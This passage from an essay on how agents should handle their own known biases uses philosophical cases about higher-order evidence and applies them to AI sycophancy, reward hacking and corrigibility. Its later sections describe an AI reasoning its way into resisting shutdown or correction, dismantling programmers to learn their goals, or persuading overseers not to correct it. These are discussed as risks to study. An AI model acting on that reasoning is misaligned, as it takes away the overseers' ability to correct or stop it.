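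But descriptions of good behavior produced the largest improvement in Tice and colleagues' experiment and reduced reward hacking in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Tice and colleagues' descriptions were also close to being examples, because each described what an AI system chose in a particular situation and why it rejected the alternative. A model trained on thousands of these has been shown the corrected behavior many times, although in the third person. A report that only describes a model as sycophantic does not show it what a better answer would look like.

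The contribution of each form is harder to judge, because none of these studies compared descriptions with examples of the same correction on one model, using equal amounts of text. Hu and colleagues used tens of millions of tokens to lower reward hacking by about one percentage point from a rate already below 5%. Wei and colleagues changed most of the larger models' answers on false sums with a short course of fine-tuning, but they started with models that nearly always gave in, so the two results cannot show which method is more efficient.

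Inoculation complicates the comparison further, because it trains the model on examples of the flaw together with a description of it, and still reduces the flaw. The description changes what the model learns from the examples. When the prompt asks for agreement, a model that agrees with a mistaken user is following instructions, so it has less reason to learn agreement as a general habit.

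## What should an agent do once it learns that it is biased?

The table shows six ways an agent can respond when it learns that it is biased, using the example of the lawyer who overrates her clients' chances.

| Option | What the lawyer would do | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the judgment | Take points off her forecast | The direction of the bias and its size in this case |
| Lower her confidence | Treat her forecast as less certain | How often forecasts like this one turn out right |
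| Follow a fixed rule | List the weaknesses of every case before forecasting | Which rule helps and when to apply it |
| Consult a judge without the bias | Ask a colleague who doesn't know which side she represents | Who lacks the bias |
| Bind her later choices | Commit now to accepting any settlement above a set amount | When her judgment will be skewed, before it happens |
| Accept correction from outside | Let her firm overrule her forecast | That other people can see errors she can't |

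Psychologists have mostly studied how well people adjust their judgments and follow rules. Philosophers have focused on confidence, especially whether someone who has reasoned correctly should become less sure of her conclusion when she learns that her reasoning may be faulty.

### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

Higher-order evidence is evidence about the reliability of one's own reasoning, rather than about the question one is reasoning about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* introduces it with the example of Aisha, a pilot who wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her dials, gauges and maps support one answer with 99% certainty, but she has to do some calculations to find out which. She correctly calculates that she has enough. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning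 while leaving people feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get the right answer only half the time.

The altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, and the dials still support the same answer. But the pilot would be reckless to head out over the Pacific.

Aisha's doubt differs from an ordinary reason to change one's mind. Someone who believes a wall is red because it looks red, and then learns that a red light is shining on it, can still say she responded sensibly to what she saw. Aisha can't say this about her calculation, because she now doubts that the dials ever supported her answer.

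She also can't settle the doubt by looking at the dials again. If she argued that the dials show she has enough fuel, that she concluded this, and that she must therefore be immune to hypoxia, she would be relying on the calculation she has reason to distrust. Many philosophers therefore think she has to estimate her reliability independently of that calculation. A lawyer who rereads her file and finds the case as strong as she first thought has the same problem.

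The doubt applies only to Aisha. Someone on the ground who reads the same figures has no reason to share it, so Aisha could radio the figures down and ask for that person's answer. That would also help her find out which answer is right, which she can't do by becoming less confident.

### Matching confidence to reliability

Some philosophers, including Adam Elga and David Christensen, think Aisha should be about 50% confident that she has enough fuel. They think her confidence should match her expected reliability, meaning how often she would expect to be right in such circumstances before considering the details of her calculation.

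In *Respecting All The Evidence*, Sliwa and Horowitz defend a version of this view using the example of Anton, an anesthesiologist. Anton studies a patient's medical evidence and correctly concludes that dose B is right and dose A is wrong. The hospital's chef then confesses to putting reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's frittata. Doctors who have eaten such mushrooms choose the right dose only 60% of the time. The mushrooms were in fact ordinary porcini, but neither man knows this. Sliwa and Horowitz think Anton should now be 60% confident in dose B.

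Sliwa and Horowitz reject the simplest rule that gives this result, which is to reach a conclusion and then give it a probability equal to one's expected reliability. Suppose Anton's colleague Anna misreads the same evidence, chooses dose A and hears the same confession. Under the simple rule, she should be 60% confident in A and would count as fully rational despite her mistake. Under Sliwa and Horowitz's principle, both doctors should be 60% confident in B, because the evidence supports B.

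Their principle describes the ideal answer better, but Anna can't use it to find her mistake. She believes the evidence supports A, so if she tries to follow the principle, she will still end up 60% confident in the wrong dose.

The pilot's case also differs from the lawyer's, because the hypoxia in the example makes Aisha unreliable without pushing her toward either answer. *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* includes an example closer to a systematic bias. A detective is investigating a butler who is his friend, and he knows the friendship inclines him to think the butler innocent.

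Suppose the detective investigates 100 friends, half of them guilty. He clears all 50 innocent friends and 25 of the guilty ones, so he is right 75% of the time. But of the 75 friends he clears, only 50 are innocent, so he should be about 67% confident when he clears someone. The 25 friends he finds guilty are all guilty, so he has no reason to doubt those verdicts. If he lowered his confidence to 75% in every case, he would be too confident when he clears a friend and not confident enough when he finds one guilty.

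An agent with a directional bias needs to know how reliable it is when it reaches a particular conclusion. A sycophantic model, for example, has more reason to doubt itself when it agrees with a user than when it disagrees.

### The case for keeping the original conclusion

Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, questions whether higher-order evidence can override correct reasoning in this way. The argument is clearest if Aisha's dials logically guarantee that she has enough fuel, rather than just making it likely. Learning about the altitude doesn't weaken that guarantee. If rationality requires people to believe what their evidence guarantees, then telling Aisha to suspend judgment means telling her to violate a requirement that still applies to her.

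One could add an exception for people who may be impaired to the rule that Aisha should believe what the dials guarantee. But she could also get evidence that she is bad at applying the exception, which would then need an exception of its own. Ranking the rules doesn't help, because she could have reason to doubt the ranking. This could go on forever unless some rule is immune to doubt, and if one rule can be immune, it is unclear why it shouldn't be the original one.

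According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that we should reject the idea that higher-order evidence defeats beliefs in this way. In *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, Conee interprets the conclusion more narrowly, as denying that higher-order evidence has unlimited power to defeat beliefs, and argues that some theories escape the main argument.

If Aisha's reasoning still justifies her conclusion, she can be confident that she has enough fuel while also believing that her evidence probably doesn't support this. Philosophers call this combination epistemic akrasia. Sliwa and Horowitz argue that it leads to absurd results when the situation repeats. Suppose Anton works out doses for many patients after the chef's confession and stays confident in each one. Looking back, he believes that he got them all right, although he had expected to get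 only 60% right. He concludes that the mushrooms must not have affected him, even though he has checked none of the doses and is relying only on his own opinions about them.

If he were 60% confident in each dose, he would expect about 60% of them to be right, and the record would not surprise him. A lawyer could make Anton's mistake by counting the verdicts she disagreed with as errors by the judge.

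In later work, even Lasonen-Aarnio criticizes a pilot who flies on. She argues that Aisha would be responding correctly to her evidence but showing a bad disposition, because someone who ignores signs of her own impairment will often make mistakes.

The view also gives Aisha little practical guidance. On this view, she should keep her conclusion if she calculated correctly, but she can't tell whether she did.

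### Plans to follow and plans to make

*An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (Schoenfield 2018) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Someone who needs to leave the house at 10:30 but always runs half an hour late should plan to leave at 10. Although leaving at 10:30 would be the best plan if they followed it, leaving at 10 is the best plan to make because they will probably leave late.

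Schoenfield applies the same distinction to beliefs. If Aisha could be certain of reading her evidence correctly, she would do best to be 99% confident in the answer it supports. But she has to choose a plan knowing that, at this altitude, she will pick the wrong answer half the time.

A common way to score a forecast is to square the distance between the stated probability and the truth, so that a lower score is better. If Aisha is right with probability *r* and gives her answer a probability of *x*, her average penalty is:

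average penalty = *r*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *r*)*x*²

This is smallest when *x* equals *r*. The table shows the results for three plans when *r* is 0.5.

| Confidence she plans to have in her answer | Penalty if she is right | Penalty if she is wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.49 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If she could follow the first plan perfectly, always putting 99% on the answer the evidence supports, her average penalty would be only about 0.01. It is therefore the best plan to follow, even though it is the worst of the three to make. Schoenfield proves that planning for 50% confidence does best under any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which people expect their best score from the probabilities they actually hold.

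This explains why both sides seem right. The dials support 99% confidence, and an agent who responded to them perfectly would be more accurate. But an agent who suspects she is impaired should plan to be less confident, even if she turns out to be unimpaired.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections by Sophie Horowitz to judging plans by their consequences. The best plan might include eating a sandwich before reasoning, which doesn't look like a principle of rational belief, and it might differ from person to person. Both are problems for a general theory of rationality, but they matter less to someone who just wants to make fewer errors, because she can eat the sandwich and doesn't need a plan that suits everyone.

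Schoenfield assumes the hypoxia won't affect Aisha's ability to carry out the plan, which is a more serious limitation in practice. A pilot who is too confused to calculate her fuel correctly may also forget to doubt the calculation.

### An agent that doesn't trust its own corrections

Aisha's passengers can't easily take the controls from her. AI researchers worry about a similar situation, in which a system has a flaw and can stop people from fixing it. According to *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, its authors proposed in 2014 that researchers look for ways to make highly capable AI systems corrigible, and some leading AI companies have since adopted this as a goal. This is difficult because a system is unlikely to achieve its goal once it stops running, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid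 being shut down.

Yudkowsky's "hard problem of corrigibility" is to build an agent that thinks about itself the way its programmers do (Arbital, *Hard problem of corrigibility*). Such an agent would believe, as its programmers do, that it is incomplete, that they may have made mistakes in building it, and that it would be dangerous for it to do anything drastic without asking. It would also see their attempts to correct it as a good thing.

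Suppose an agent knows that it overestimates the benefits of its plans by 20%. A self-correcting agent subtracts 20% and carries out whichever plan still looks best. A corrigible agent would also consider that it may have miscalculated the 20%, or that its plans may have a flaw it has never thought of. It would let the programmers examine the plan first, even if it calculated that doing so would achieve nothing.

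Making an agent uncertain about its goals is not enough to make it consult its programmers, because it can weight each possible goal by its probability and take whichever action scores best on average. If its designers tell it that the right goal depends on the programmers, a sufficiently advanced agent might take the programmers apart to learn everything about them, then act without consulting them. Arbital's account calls for something closer to humility, in which the agent allows that its whole method of handling uncertainty could be wrong.

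Yudkowsky hopes that this attitude has a simple core that doesn't depend on the details of human values, so that aliens building an AI would want the same thing from it. But developers would find it hard to test whether a system had the attitude, because it might accept correction while it is less capable than people and behave differently once it is more capable. Arbital therefore recommends the attitude only as a second line of defense, alongside specific measures such as a reliable button for suspending the system.

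### Learning enough to stop deferring

If an agent defers to people only because they know something it doesn't, it may stop deferring once it has learned what they know. *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response by Yudkowsky's organization, MIRI, to the research program of Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell's group wants to build AI systems that pursue people's preferences instead of goals of their own.

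Suppose an AI thinks that one of three very different goals is right, that each is equally likely, and that people know which. Achieving the right goal completely is worth 100 points, and achieving a wrong one is worth nothing. People are less capable than the AI, so they would score 70 on their own.

| What the AI does | Average score it expects |
|---|---|
| Picks one of the goals and pursues it | 33 |
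| Pursues a compromise between all three | 40 |
| Lets people shut it down and pursue the right goal themselves | 70 |
| Watches people until it knows the right goal, then pursues it | 95 |

The AI would accept being shut down if it couldn't watch first and then act. But watching and then acting scores higher than shutdown, even after a 5-point deduction for the delay. Since the AI can foresee this from the start, it has a reason to resist being shut down before it has learned anything.

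This might be a good outcome if the AI learned the right goal. But the 95 points come from the AI's own formula for working out people's goals from their behavior. If the formula is wrong, the AI can learn all it can from its observations and still end up with a goal that nobody wants. Because it would no longer be uncertain about that goal, it would have no reason to listen when people object.

The essay considers several ways to keep the AI uncertain about the right goal, but each undermines its reason to defer to people. If people know the right goal and act on it, the AI can learn the goal by watching them. If their behavior is too ambiguous to reveal the goal, then their behavior must serve every goal the AI still thinks possible reasonably well, and the AI could probably find something that serves all those goals better. If nothing the AI could observe would settle which goal is right,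 it has no reason to consult people and will eventually act on the average of the possible goals.

The same problem would arise if programmers noticed that the formula was wrong and tried to replace it. The AI would judge the replacement by the existing formula and would have a reason to resist.

The essay accepts the reply that an AI with the right formula wouldn't need to defer once it had learned enough, but adds that as of 2017 nobody had proposed a formal version that survived criticism. The disagreement is therefore partly about how confident developers could be in such a formula. If they can't be sure it is right, they need the AI to keep accepting correction after it has stopped learning.

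A reader commenting on Arbital's page suggests making the AI more cautious. If most of its possible goals carried an enormous penalty for missing a small target, it might take only small steps until it was more certain. That could make the learning period safer, but the AI would stop being cautious once it became certain, even if it was wrong.

Another proposal, which Wilbin describes on the Effective Altruism Forum, is to make corrigibility the AI's only goal. It is called Corrigibility as a Singular Target. Earlier researchers tried to combine corrigibility with a useful goal such as curing cancer, but the useful goal gives the system reasons to resist interference. An AI whose only goal was to keep people in charge would not have this conflict, and learning more about people's preferences would not give it a reason to take over. But developers would still have to instill exactly that goal,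 and an AI that had learned a slightly different one might resist correction.

The debate about the pilot suggests that an agent that learns it is biased may have reason to keep deferring even after it gathers more evidence. *Problem of fully updated deference* asks why an agent that sees people trying to shut it down wouldn't take this into account and then trust its new conclusion. Aisha could collect much more information about her fuel and still have reason to doubt her answer, because she would be processing it with the same brain. Similarly, an AI that knew that systems like it infer the wrong goal half the time would have reason to defer however much more it observed.

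This would work only if the AI accepted an estimate of its reliability that doesn't depend on the reasoning in question, and avoided Anton's mistake of using its own conclusions to show that it had become reliable. The reply therefore explains why a well-informed agent might rationally keep deferring, but not how to build one that does. The essay suggests that the agent may need to believe that any conclusion it reaches about its goals will be wrong, even after accounting for this belief, which would leave shutting down as its best choice.

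### When the bias affects the choice of remedy

All six options become less useful if the bias also affects the agent's decision about when to use them. A hypoxic pilot feels clear-headed, so she may decide that she doesn't need to doubt herself today.

Consider again the lawyer who overrates her injury claims by 20 points but not her contract disputes, with equal numbers of each. Suppose she has an unbiased colleague who would correct any forecast, but she consults him only when she feels unsure. If her optimism makes her feel sure about the injury claims, she will ask him only about contract disputes, where he has nothing to correct, and her average error will stay at 10 points. If she tossed a coin to decide whether to consult him, he would correct half of her injury forecasts, and her average error would fall to 5 points. If she consulted him every time, it would fall to zero.

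Language models have shown a similar pattern when judging disputes between a user and someone else. They adopted the verdict of a copy of themselves that wasn't told which party was the user more often when that verdict favored the user.

Adjusting the judgment is especially vulnerable to the bias, because the agent has to decide both whether to adjust and by how much. Lowering confidence is somewhat safer, since the agent can use an outside record of its reliability. But it still has to accept that the record applies to the present case, and a biased agent may find reasons to make an exception.

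A fixed rule or a routine consultation can still work despite the bias if it is triggered by something the bias doesn't affect. For a pilot with hypoxia, "radio the ground whenever the altimeter reads above a certain height" is a much better rule than "radio the ground whenever you feel confused", because hypoxia can keep the pilot from noticing the confusion.

Binding works if the agent can commit while the bias is absent. Aisha could decide before takeoff what she will do at high altitude. The present-biased agent with the cinema coupon would also gain by committing early to a later film. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, an essay on decision theory, says that leaving a decision to one's later self is usually sensible, because the later self will know more, but not if its estimates are predictably wrong. Someone who binds herself gives up that later knowledge, so she should do it only if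 she expects the bias to do more harm than losing that knowledge would. And if the bias is always present, as the lawyer's optimism may be, the lawyer might commit herself to holding out for too large a settlement.

If other people can intervene without the agent's consent, they can correct it even when it doesn't recognize that it needs correcting. But they may share its bias or have one of their own. Users' approval, for example, is a form of outside correction that helped make language models sycophantic. An agent may also talk its overseers out of correcting it.

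None of this settles who should choose the rule, or what an agent should do if it comes to doubt the rule. The second problem also arises for the principle that people should lower their confidence when they have reason to doubt their reasoning, since they could have reason to doubt that principle too. Elga exempts the principle from doubt. Blessenohl argues in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary* that there is no good justification for a similar exemption for disagreements about how to respond to disagreement. Christensen thinks people should keep following the principle even while they rationally doubt it.

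An automatic system can have the effect Christensen wants without persuading anyone. If Aisha's plane descended by itself whenever the cabin ran short of oxygen, it would protect her even if she was convinced she didn't need to descend. But it would also overrule her when her reasoning was sound. In the original example, she had calculated correctly and very probably had enough fuel, so a rule that made her turn back would probably have kept her from reaching Hawaii.
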